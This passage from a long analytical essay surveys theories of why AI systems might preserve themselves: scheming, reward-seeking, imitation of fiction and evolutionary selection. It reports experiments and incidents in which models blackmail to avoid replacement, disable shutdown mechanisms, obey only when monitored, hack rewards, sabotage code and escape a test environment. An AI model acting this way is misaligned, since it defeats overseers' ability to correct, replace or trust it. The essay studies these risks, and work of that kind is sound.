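The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the most thorough early treatment of scheming in *Scheming AIs*, published in November 2023, eight months after Hendrycks's paper. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A schemer wants something that influence after release would help it get. Carlsmith borrowed the word from Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk.

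Carlsmith listed three requirements. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode ends. It must also believe that earning reward now will help it get what it wants later.

Instrumental convergence enters the account at the third requirement. A wish for paperclips in the distant future does not by itself improve a program's test results. But if the agent works out that it can make paperclips only if it reaches release with its goal intact, and that training would change the goal if it scored poorly, it has a reason to write the highest-scoring program it can. The high score then strengthens every pattern that led to the program, including the wish for paperclips. Selection keeps the goal only because instrumental reasoning led the agent from that goal to behaviour that training rewards.

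By the same reasoning, the schemer has a motive to resist replacement by a model with different goals, though it has no attachment to its own operation. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a schemer with a better plan might risk its place in the company's products by copying its weights elsewhere, making a deal with its developers or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. It may also mistake a trap for a real opportunity and lose everything. They therefore doubt that schemers are perfectly suited to selection.

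Carlsmith was unsure that scheming would protect the model's goals. He imagined stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn a fortune for charity, while a machine constantly adjusted his brain to make him better at it, and thought he might end up caring mostly about bricks. He also raised an objection, which he credited to Katja Grace, that once a model is scheming, almost any long-term goal would lead it to behave the same way, so nothing in training would keep the original goal from changing.

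A schemer may also have to wait for several generations of models. If GPT-6 is too weak to escape but GPT-8 will be strong enough, GPT-6's best option may be to influence its successors' values. Carlsmith thought that the two models' values would probably be much closer to each other than to those of a given group of people, in which case GPT-6 could accept being replaced. He also considered models that value their own survival even if their other goals change. Such models would have a reason to scheme even if scheming didn't protect their other goals. But this weakens the argument that almost any goal would lead to scheming, because the model would have to value survival in particular.

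Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human and was trained with the standard methods of the time. He said the number was a gut estimate. It reflects his conflicting impressions that a great many goals could motivate scheming, but that scheming is quite a specific explanation for why any actual model does well.

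Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tried to produce the behaviour without showing the model examples of it. They gave a model the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, taught it how oversight works, and had it value staying in use only as a means to helping people. They then rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful, such as steering customers towards a more expensive plan. Training made the model much more likely to obey the rules when it found evidence of monitoring than when it did not. The model often reasoned that the company might otherwise withdraw it and leave future users without its help.

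Every rewarded episode was monitored, so obeying only under observation scored as well as always obeying. This supports the claim that reward can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour in training. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training creates schemers, because the experimenters had supplied the goal. A comparison model without the added traits mostly did not develop the behaviour, and the schemer's habits did not extend to self-preservation on a separate test.

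### Mixtures of narrower motives

A model could also earn the maximum reward through several narrow motives, each covering part of its training. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a kludge. The agent in the bottom row of the table wants to pass tests and impress the reward model, and has no view about its future. If it were being replaced, it would probably follow its habits, which in most cases means not reacting.

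A model could still learn habits that help preserve it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues note that a model can't finish a long task if somebody shuts it off, so training can reinforce avoiding shutdown. For example, an agent that has often earned reward by restarting crashed programs might restart one that its operator stopped on purpose. This habit resembles the inherited ones in Hendrycks's account, except that it comes from rewards during training rather than from customers' choices.

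Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect training to produce a general motive rather than a collection of habits. When a model meets a new kind of exercise, none of its habits fit, but a general motive such as reward-seeking will help if the model can work out what will score well. Training will then strengthen that motive again. Language models learn general rules of text instead of memorising every sentence for a similar reason. But this depends on how varied training is. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

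### Whether reward becomes a goal

The case for mixtures predates the behavioural selection model. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputed the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments mostly concern rubbish, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns about the button, it will never have acted for the sake of the button and will have no obvious reason to seize it.

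Turner also thought that an appeal to selection would wrongly imply that animals aim to spread their genes, because evolution selected for the spread of genes. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, selecting for reward also selects equally for reaching the object and for reaching red things.

This is a good objection to the claim that training must produce reward-seekers. It is much weaker against Mallen and Shlegeris, who count the robot's habits as one of the possible outcomes. In a footnote, Carlsmith had suggested a different comparison with evolution, in which human technology is frozen and natural selection continues for a vastly longer time. The people who eventually dominate might value spreading their genes, or might just want as many children as possible. They might also have long-term aims and spread their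 genes to gain power for those aims, which would make them the counterparts of schemers. Carlsmith did not claim to know which group would win.

Turner has since withdrawn part of the 2022 case, which had relied on the idea that an agent learns about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner acknowledged that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen these thoughts. Turner still predicted that standard training would not by itself produce a model that mainly seeks reward, citing an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", in a sense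 closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The commenter took this as evidence that models are partly fitness-seekers rather than pure reward-seekers.

An experiment on o3 suggests the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of the model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, some saying that the grader rewards completing a task no matter what and others that it rewards honesty. The copies then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

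| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks will earn reward. But only a model that seeks the grader's approval to avoid modification would be protecting itself, and Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish such a model from one that values approval in itself.

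### Counting possible schemers

If several motives earn the same reward, which ones the model ends up with depends on other influences on training. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with updating a prior probability on evidence, where reward is the evidence and the prior includes what the model learned in pretraining and which patterns are easy for a network to learn.

Carlsmith's main reason for taking schemers seriously was a counting argument. A reward-seeker has to want reward, whereas a schemer could want almost any outcome far enough in the future, such as more paperclips or more happiness. There are more ways to be a schemer, so training seems more likely to produce one. Carlsmith distrusted the strict version of this argument and gave more weight to a looser one, that the many ways scheming could arise are a reason to take it seriously.

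Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. Researchers had trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. The number of ways to get those examples right and answer every other problem arbitrarily has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these ways are useless for addition. By the counting logic, the network should have memorised its examples and failed at everything else, but it learned to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities does not predict what training will find, and that the looser argument has the same fault.

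A count does mean little without knowing what networks learn easily, but the parody doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on the first new problem, while a schemer can solve new problems as well as an honest model does. That networks generalise well therefore doesn't establish why a particular network is behaving well.

Belrose and Pope also argue directly that scheming would be hard for networks to learn. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching, but networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually. Carlsmith replied that any evidence that training disfavours schemers is worth arguing for directly. In an experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, a model did learn to change its behaviour according to signs of monitoring, though only after a good deal of preparation.

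Carlsmith had himself explained how training could overcome a large number of schemer-like goals. If there were 2 to the power of 100 of them (more than a million trillion trillion) for every goal of another kind, a hundred training updates that each ruled out half of those remaining would bring the ratio down to one to one. This works only if something in training penalises scheming.

Extra reasoning might be penalised in this way, because a schemer has to work out that reward serves its real goal before it starts pursuing reward. In Carlsmith's rough calculation, a network that can perform 10,000 steps in sequence uses ten of them for this reasoning, or 0.1% of its computation. A schemer's goal can be simpler and so take fewer parameters to store, but even a complex concept such as honesty might take only a millionth of the network's parameters (0.0001%). He guessed that the extra computation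 would matter more than the saved parameters. The estimate is now dated, because companies train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes ten extra steps a much smaller share of the computation.

Mallen draws a different conclusion from the same extra reasoning. In training, a schemer never needs the part of its reasoning that tells it to stop pursuing reward once reward no longer serves its goal. According to the Redwood Research essay, that unused part might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. If the result were an influence-seeker, self-preservation would have changed from a step in a plan to a final goal.

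### What testing leaves behind

Companies also test models before release, and change the training if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions neglected this stage. It puts reward-seekers at a disadvantage, because an honest test can expose them. Schemers and influence-seekers want the model to be released, so they have a reason to pass the tests.

Suppose a hundred training runs produce 60 models with the intended motives, 30 reward-seekers, and 10 schemers or influence-seekers. A test catches 24 of the reward-seekers but only one of the last ten. Among the 75 models left, the share with unwanted motives has fallen from 40% to 20%, but the share of schemers and influence-seekers has risen from 10% to 12%. Some of these schemers and influence-seekers pass because they understand the test, unlike the undetectable variety of agent in the breeding example.

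Developers can make this worse by training against the test, which may teach a model to behave well only when it suspects a test. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mallen argues that a company whose models keep failing has three bad options: release a model with visible faults, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. The competitive pressure between firms that Hendrycks described can therefore affect which motives survive inside a model.

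### Selection inside a model and between models

The two kinds of selection are otherwise quite separate.

| | Within training | Between systems |
|---|---|---|
| What gains or loses ground | A pattern inside one model | A model, or a design that several firms use |
| Where variation comes from | Gradient updates, the small changes training makes to the weights | New designs, data, instructions and tools |
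| What selects | The training signal | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |
| What success consists of | More influence over the model's behaviour | More copies, longer use or imitation by rivals |

Patterns inside a model displace one another as they grow, but they don't reproduce. In this they resemble the empires that Godfrey-Smith treated as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Gradient updates also differ from random mutations, because the training program calculates which changes to the weights would make highly rewarded actions more likely.

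Selection within training can happen without competing firms. OpenMind, the imaginary monopoly in Hendrycks's paper, could accidentally train a schemer even with trustworthy researchers and no rivals. Customers can also spread a trait that training never rewarded, as when hospitals keep the scheduling program that is hardest to remove. Sometimes training and customers favour the same trait. A reward model may give high scores to a charming chatbot, and users may then refuse to give the chatbot up.

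All this is compatible with Drexler's account of training, in which developers select for performance on tasks. But he inferred that a drive to survive would arise only under particular conditions. The table of rewards gives a reason to be cautious about that inference, because selecting for performance can't rule out a different motive that produces the same performance.

### Reflection

The behavioural selection model treats motives as products of what training rewarded, and largely leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on them. Oliver Habryka, a moderator of the forum where the essay appeared, commented that he expected reflection to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Mallen later agreed that the original essay should have made this omission clearer, and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of those motives. Mallen added that many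 human motives come from culture and not from selection among our distant ancestors.

Something like culture could develop among copies of a model that share a memory. A note that leads each copy to repeat it would spread without any change to the weights. Mallen and Shlegeris included this possibility as an extension of their theory, but called discussion of it quite speculative.

Reflection matters particularly for the fitness-seekers that seem least likely to resist replacement. As the Redwood Research essay explains, it is unclear what a model that wanted reward would have reason to do if it controlled its own reward process. A goal that concerns only the current episode also gives a model little reason to pass that goal on to its future self, whereas even a weak long-term goal does. A reward-seeker with a slight interest in the distant future might therefore come to care mainly about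 the future after thinking about its values for long enough. It would then have a reason to resist replacement that it lacked when its developers tested it.

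## The view that models imitate human self-preservation

On the imitation view, models sometimes resist shutdown because they imitate human writing. Before reinforcement learning begins, a model has already learned to continue almost every kind of human writing. Most of the people who wrote it wanted to stay alive, and many wrote about machines that wanted the same. When a prompt describes an AI about to be switched off, the model therefore produces what usually comes next in such a scene.

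Boudry opens his essay for Human Progress with the best-known example, from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, learns that the astronauts plan to disconnect it and starts killing them. When the survivor pulls out its memory modules, it tells him that it is afraid. To predict text like this well, a network has to learn how a threatened machine behaves in fiction, just as it has to learn how a jealous colleague behaves, and it can learn both without having anything at stake.

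Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, says that a model writes "rogue-AI-consistent text" when given the opening of a story in which a machine turns on its makers, and romance when given a love story. He therefore regards such behaviour as role-play that depends on context rather than a property of the model. Boudry quotes Krier on this point and, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds Krier's complaint that forecasters assume AI capabilities must arrive as "a unitary entity with drives of its own".

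Boudry applies this to a test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he dropped a plan to replace it. Any other ending would have surprised Boudry, because the prompt contained so many hints, including colleagues who mourned the AI like a friend facing execution. In the comments on the Human Progress newsletter, he makes a similar argument about experiments in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Models that disabled the mechanism under one wording of the prompt complied under another, which he takes as a sign of role-play.

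That is good evidence against a fixed drive to survive, but weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning, because an instrumental reason to stay on also depends on the task and the instructions. Boudry also compared the behaviour to ChatGPT's love letters, which can be convincing although ChatGPT is not in love. A reader replied that if we say a model cares about answering a question correctly, we should also say it cares about staying on when it blocks a shutdown to answer.

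### The assistant as a character

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a network that has only been pretrained may respond to a question about the capital of France with a list of similar questions. If the question instead appears in a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant, the most likely continuation is a correct answer. The assistant therefore starts out as a character in a document, and later training shapes what sort of character it is.

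In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop this idea, which they say is not new, into a general account of AI assistants. They argue that pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, with each training example serving as evidence about who that character is.

Suppose the network at first gives a 5% probability to a malicious assistant and 95% to a well-meaning one, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to put a security hole in a program without being asked. Training on one such program raises the probability of the malicious character to about 34%, and a second raises it to 84%. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters will write it, so the example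 is no longer evidence of malice. Researchers have found that adding such requests to the training prompts prevents the wider change in behavior. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat all later training as an update of probabilities, but they find the picture useful.

They also describe behaviour that training is unlikely to have rewarded. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI takeover. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. Researchers also found evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity that strongly controls this kind of learned misbehaviour also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

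In this account, unlike Krier's, a character can have stable preferences, and training makes one character the default. Marks and colleagues say that because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict it will not want to be retrained to answer them. A person with principles might react this way, but Omohundro also predicted this reaction from agents protecting their goals. Calling the behaviour role-play does not rule out a persistent objective, because the role may include one.

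### Changing the training text

If models copy the AI characters they read about, changing those characters should change the models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text. For the other two, they added invented articles, papers and stories to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in the text for one model and well in the text for the other.

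The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them bad. The bad action would help with many goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the documents also affected the models' choices in situations they didn't cover.

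| Training text | Bad choices, situations the invented documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose badly 50% of the time. The ordinary model already did so 45% of the time, so the rise to 51% could mean that its choices became more random, rather than biased toward the wrong answer. The extra bad examples made no difference in situations that the documents did not cover. The experiment is much stronger evidence that reading about well-behaved AI improves a model than that reading about rogue AI corrupts it. However, removing AI text also improved the model, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

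All four models then went through the same assistant training. With a standard instruction to behave well, the model that had read the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read extra bad examples also chose badly less often than the ordinary model, contrary to what simple imitation predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The harm did last in some versions where they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining. None of this training included reinforcement learning on gradable tasks, and the models were too weak to work as agents, so the results concern only their written choices.

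In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the released Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the problem was mainly a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without the tools that an agent uses. In an unfamiliar role, the model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

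To change those expectations, they trained models on invented stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

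Anthropic went further in public, saying that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments do not quite establish that. Better stories can improve a model's behaviour even if stories about evil AI did not cause the problem, and Kutasov and colleagues did not train a version of Claude without such text for comparison. Training on conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, without any such stories, also reduced bad behaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three tests.

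They also found that training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation in similar tests reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained the model's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. This result fits the idea of a character better, because a person's reasons usually reveal more about their character than a single good act does.

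Text can also make a model more inclined to preserve itself. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers that treat continued operation as valuable. One answer, to the question "Are you alive?", is that the model is not biologically alive but that shutdown would destroy accumulated context and unfinished work. In 36 test scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, the models trained on carefully rewritten answers of this kind showed the most self-preservation. In a conversation that scored 8 out of 10, the model argued for its own survival but did not refuse to be shut down or deceive anybody.

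Changing a model's training data has limits as a remedy. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well) as a helpful way to reveal those flaws to developers. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to exploit flaws without becoming worse in other ways, but the model still became misaligned.

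### A survival instinct at second hand

A model that imitates humans could plead for its life even if none of its goals depended on surviving and it were the only AI in the world. The imitation explanation therefore requires neither the premises of the instrumental argument nor competition among AI systems.

The drive that the model imitates is nevertheless a product of evolution. Zador and LeCun were right in 2019 that AI systems had not gone through natural selection, but the ancestors of the people who wrote the training text had. A survival instinct can reach a model through that text without any selection among machines. This also weakens the contrast Bostrom drew in 2012 between an evolved alien, whose motives we might recognise, and an artificial mind, which need not share them. He was writing before companies trained AI systems on trillions of words of human writing.

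That writing includes the instrumental argument itself. Tice and colleagues note that models are trained on technical work on AI safety as well as science fiction, and they use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that predictions of misalignment help bring it about. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, a model about to commit blackmail reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests and that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". This is the same reasoning as Russell's coffee argument, applied to a different goal. The transcript alone cannot show whether the model worked this out from its goal or imitated what a fictional machine would say.

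Imitation also gives Hendrycks's argument from natural selection another way for AIs to inherit traits. Marks and colleagues point out that information about earlier chatbots ends up in the training data of later ones. If people share a chatbot's most moving pleas for survival, its successors will be trained on more of them, even if their developers never reuse its weights.

### Behaviour that grows with reinforcement learning

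Perez and colleagues (2023) found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown in questionnaires after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts. A simple imitation account does not explain this increase, because the pretraining text is the same before and after reinforcement learning.

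A defender can answer that training changed which character the model imitates. If people give higher marks to an assistant that seems devoted to helping, training will favour a devoted character, which might well say it wants to continue. This could also explain why shutdown resistance varies between companies' models. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues from this variation that the resistance must come from particular training choices and not from language models as such. Those choices could bring out different characters in models trained on similar text.

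This reply is plausible but makes the view harder to test. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness made models better behaved, and defenders could attribute that to a change of character too. To predict whether training will improve or worsen behavior, they have to specify which characters would do what the training rewards. They can do this for insecure code, but it is less clear what character would result from millions of programming exercises.

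The experiment on o3 by Højmark and colleagues is harder to explain by imitation. As training went on, o3's willingness to break a promise came to depend far more on what it believed its grader rewarded. Reward seems to explain this change more directly than a growing resemblance to the familiar character who cares only about marks.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without imitation, since networks that started from random weights have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without human examples. They also found signs that training affects more than what the model writes as the assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to report a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the user would ask a question about dice, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for a program to help poison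 a city's water supply. Asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the network it was trained from usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

*The persona selection model* predicts that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning will create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character. It reports no sign that its account became less reliable during 2025, when companies substantially expanded this training. A commenter on the paper suggested that the training might distort the existing character instead of switching to another. Self-preservation might then begin as imitation and grow because it helps the model finish its tasks.

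### Acting a part with real tools

Agents act by generating text, which other software turns into emails, payments and commands. An agent that is only playing a rogue machine can therefore still delete the program that would have shut it down. Boudry says nothing happened in the blackmail test beyond the generation of text, but he largely accepts this point. He writes that an AI without stable dispositions "can still wreak a lot of havoc", and advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

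He doesn't expect this imitation to lead to AI taking over the world, which he thinks would require long-term planning and a self-preserving disposition that persisted from one situation to the next. An agent that stops playing a role whenever its situation changes is indeed unlikely to carry out a plan lasting months. His confidence depends on agents remaining like that, and a reader of *What Does AI Want?* observed that they already pursue goals over increasingly long periods. Another reader cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, working over a weekend without human help. By that reader's account, they also took steps to avoid detection. This shows that agents can keep up harmful behaviour for days, but not whether they were imitating anyone.

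Whether a model is imitating self-preservation or has its own reason to resist shutdown still matters for choosing a remedy. Carlsmith, discussing evidence of scheming, sets aside the general question of role-play but thinks it matters whether models are directly imitating the kind of AI behaviour under study. If they are, developers can change the examples that models learn from or train a character that would not behave this way. If a model resists because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its work, better examples may help only until it has a strong enough reason to act differently.

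Better training has clearly helped in the original blackmail scenario, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail tests and related tests. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then reported other failures in leading companies' agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. An agent that helps a person commit fraud is not imitating the usual story about a machine that fears being switched off, so developers cannot expect to prevent every such failure by changing that story in the training data.

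## Whether the explanations compete, and what each predicts

The appendix to Hendrycks's 2023 paper contains a table of twelve contrasts between earlier thinking about dangerous AI and the evolutionary view. One row sets "instrumental convergence" against "fitness convergence", as though a reader had to choose. Six of the rows bear on self-preservation:

| Earlier view | Evolutionary view |
|---|---|
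| An advanced AI resembles an optimiser | Advanced AIs resemble living things |
| AIs will intend to disempower people | AIs can behave selfishly with or without intending to |
| Only the AI inside the leading laboratory matters | Many AI agents act in the world at once |
| An agent seeks power | Agents become fitter by using more energy or spreading their information more widely |
| An agent takes its objective to the extreme | Going to extremes can make an agent less fit |
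| Instrumental convergence | Fitness convergence |

The table doesn't define fitness convergence, and the paper supports two readings of it. In the broad sense, different AI systems acquire the same traits because those traits help them spread, much as eyes and camouflage evolved separately in different branches of life. The narrow sense, which Hendrycks spells out elsewhere in the paper, concerns goals. Some AI systems may become able to edit their own values, and he expects those that come to value their own fitness most to outcompete the rest.

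Hendrycks uses both explanations. In his pessimistic scenario, many agents develop self-preserving behaviour because they can't achieve their goals unless they continue to function, which is Omohundro's argument. He also cites Omohundro when he lists self-preservation among the traits that might help an AI spread.

Hendrycks combines the two explanations in a passage on deception. He supposes that a few AIs in a large population can behave well until they are strong enough to overcome their operators. People are less likely to switch these AIs off because they don't seem dangerous, so the deceptive trait becomes more common. Selection here explains the spread of a behavior that each AI arrives at by planning.

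### Mechanism and origin

Biologists often give more than one explanation of the same behaviour. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, separated four questions: what mechanism in the animal causes the behaviour, how it develops during the animal's life, what it is for, and how it evolved. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts these questions to AI, following a 2019 paper by Rahwan and colleagues. The question about development now covers training data and engineering methods, and the question about evolution covers the incentives that shaped the dominant models.

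Suppose an AI purchasing agent keeps finding reasons to delay its replacement by a newer one. It has worked out that the change would interrupt a negotiation it is trying to finish. It cares about finishing because its training rewarded completed negotiations. The delay keeps it in use. Agents like it are common because customers keep paying for agents they haven't replaced, and the vendor builds new versions from the ones that earn money. These four statements can all be true, and according to *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), a full explanation of an organism's behaviour must answer each of Tinbergen's four questions.

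Mechanism and development are "proximate" causes, which explain how an animal comes to do something, while function and evolution are "ultimate" causes, which explain why animals of that kind do it. Biologists usually credit this distinction to Ernst Mayr. *Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019) treats both as valid at different levels, and adds that proximate mechanisms influence later evolution. They would also influence how the purchasing agents evolve. An agent that delays its replacement out of habit will probably do so in front of its testers, who can discard it, but one that plans may cooperate until the testers have gone, so its behaviour will be harder to breed out.

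A mechanism can also stand in for natural selection. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls such a mechanism a "vicarious selector," a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, an animal's sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter berry before the berry can poison it. Heylighen regards reinforcement learning as a similar shortcut because it strengthens successful responses and weakens failures. If interruptions often made a model lose reward in training, the model might acquire an aversion to interruption that works like the taste of bitterness. It would then resist shutdown without calculating how shutdown would affect its goals.

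Self-preservation can originate in selection and operate through planning. But this doesn't fully settle whether the explanations compete, because Bostrom also makes a claim about how common the behaviour will be, namely that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means.

Instrumental convergence and natural selection offer different explanations for why many AIs would try to preserve themselves. According to instrumental convergence, each AI works out for itself that it should stay in operation. According to the evolutionary view, most AIs inherit the behaviour from systems that lasted. Both processes could be at work, but the more of the shared behaviour one of them explains, the less remains for the other to explain.

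*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names instrumental reasoning as the main reason to expect self-preservation, but adds that people could also install the goal deliberately. Some might do so because they would be happy for AI to replace humanity, and others because they want a more human-like companion. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, a law requires robots to protect their own existence. Boudry says in a footnote to his Human Progress essay that designers should reject that law.

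Bostrom's 2012 paper listed three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would want: its designers' intentions, motives inherited from a human template, and instrumental reasons. It did not list competition among machines. The human template he had in mind was a detailed software copy of a person's brain. Language models trained on human writing are much looser copies, but the same ground for prediction applies to them.

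### What the rivals claim

Hendrycks presents the evolutionary view as an improvement on earlier accounts, which he says "rely on fragile mechanisms instead of robust processes". His example is a flaw in training that makes an AI value the means to a goal as if they were the goal. He argues that natural selection does not depend on such a flaw.

Hendrycks's complaint is fair when applied to stories in which one mistake in one training run ruins the world, but it doesn't apply to the argument for instrumental convergence. In that argument, self-preservation is always a means to a goal, and the goal can be exactly what the designers intended. The coffee robot, for example, has no flaw of the kind Hendrycks describes. Selection is also less robust than he suggests for a particular trait, because Lewontin's conditions can hold while self-preservation declines.

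Boudry takes the opposite view in the Human Progress essay, writing that we shouldn't expect AI systems to develop an instinct for self-preservation unless we let them evolve through blind natural selection. Zador and LeCun took much the same position in Scientific American in 2019.

Heylighen supports the same conclusion with a theory of what goals are. A river that dries up does nothing to find more water, but a thirsty animal will travel a long way to drink. Natural selection gave the animal this drive because living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die. An AI doesn't maintain itself. If its electricity fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff deal with the problem. People select AI systems for usefulness, so the systems have only the goals that users give them.

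A goal supplied by a user is enough for the instrumental argument. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee because somebody asked for it. Heylighen also objects that no agent could work out everything that might obstruct its goal. To protect a paperclip factory, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and meteorites, every remedy for each, and the ways those remedies might interfere with one another. He thinks language models avoid this endless search by choosing steps that seem plausible in context, guided by the values in human writing.

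That is a good reason to doubt that an AI will try to eliminate every possible obstacle, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will resist being shut down. An agent that reads an email announcing its shutdown at five o'clock can notice that obstacle without listing all the others. If its work is unfinished, it could plausibly ask for more time or find a way to get it.

Freestone takes a more radical position in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *There is only one goal or drive*, accepting the alarming conclusion of the instrumental argument but saying "the working is backwards". Freestone argues that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, so self-perpetuation comes first and other goals last only if they contribute to it. Freestone calls this "sort of the opposite of instrumental convergence" and suggests the name "fitness convergence", a term Hendrycks also uses.

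Freestone admits that the argument starts from a tautology, which is too weak to support the conclusions drawn from it. An AI must exist to make paperclips, but it need not have existing as a goal. Things also last because somebody else looks after them, as a museum looks after a vase. A commenter noted that an AI would perpetuate itself mostly by satisfying its developers so that they give it more computing power. Such an AI might come to aim at satisfying developers without caring about the computing power, just as many people want sex without wanting children. Freestone replied that it was still uncertain how future AIs would reproduce.

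Freestone's essay does imply a different prediction from Omohundro's. Freestone thinks people are safe from rogue AI as long as the tasks they assign are unconnected to the AI's own survival and reproduction. Suppose a company gives an agent a six-month project and guarantees that the result won't affect whether the company keeps the agent. By Freestone's reasoning, the agent has no reason to resist being switched off in the third month. Omohundro would expect it to resist, because it can't finish the project if it is switched off.

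Hendrycks, Freestone, Boudry and Heylighen all trace drives to selection, but they disagree about whether AI is undergoing the relevant kind. Hendrycks and Freestone think it is and are worried, while Boudry and Heylighen think it isn't and are reassured. The sharpest conflict is between Boudry, who says that a drive to survive needs a Darwinian history, and Russell, who says that a capable planner needs no such history to resist shutdown.

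### A single AI with no competitors

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell imagines a coffee-fetching robot with a button that switches off the one person who might switch the robot off. Pressing the button has no downside for the robot, so the best policy is to press it, however small the chance of shutdown.

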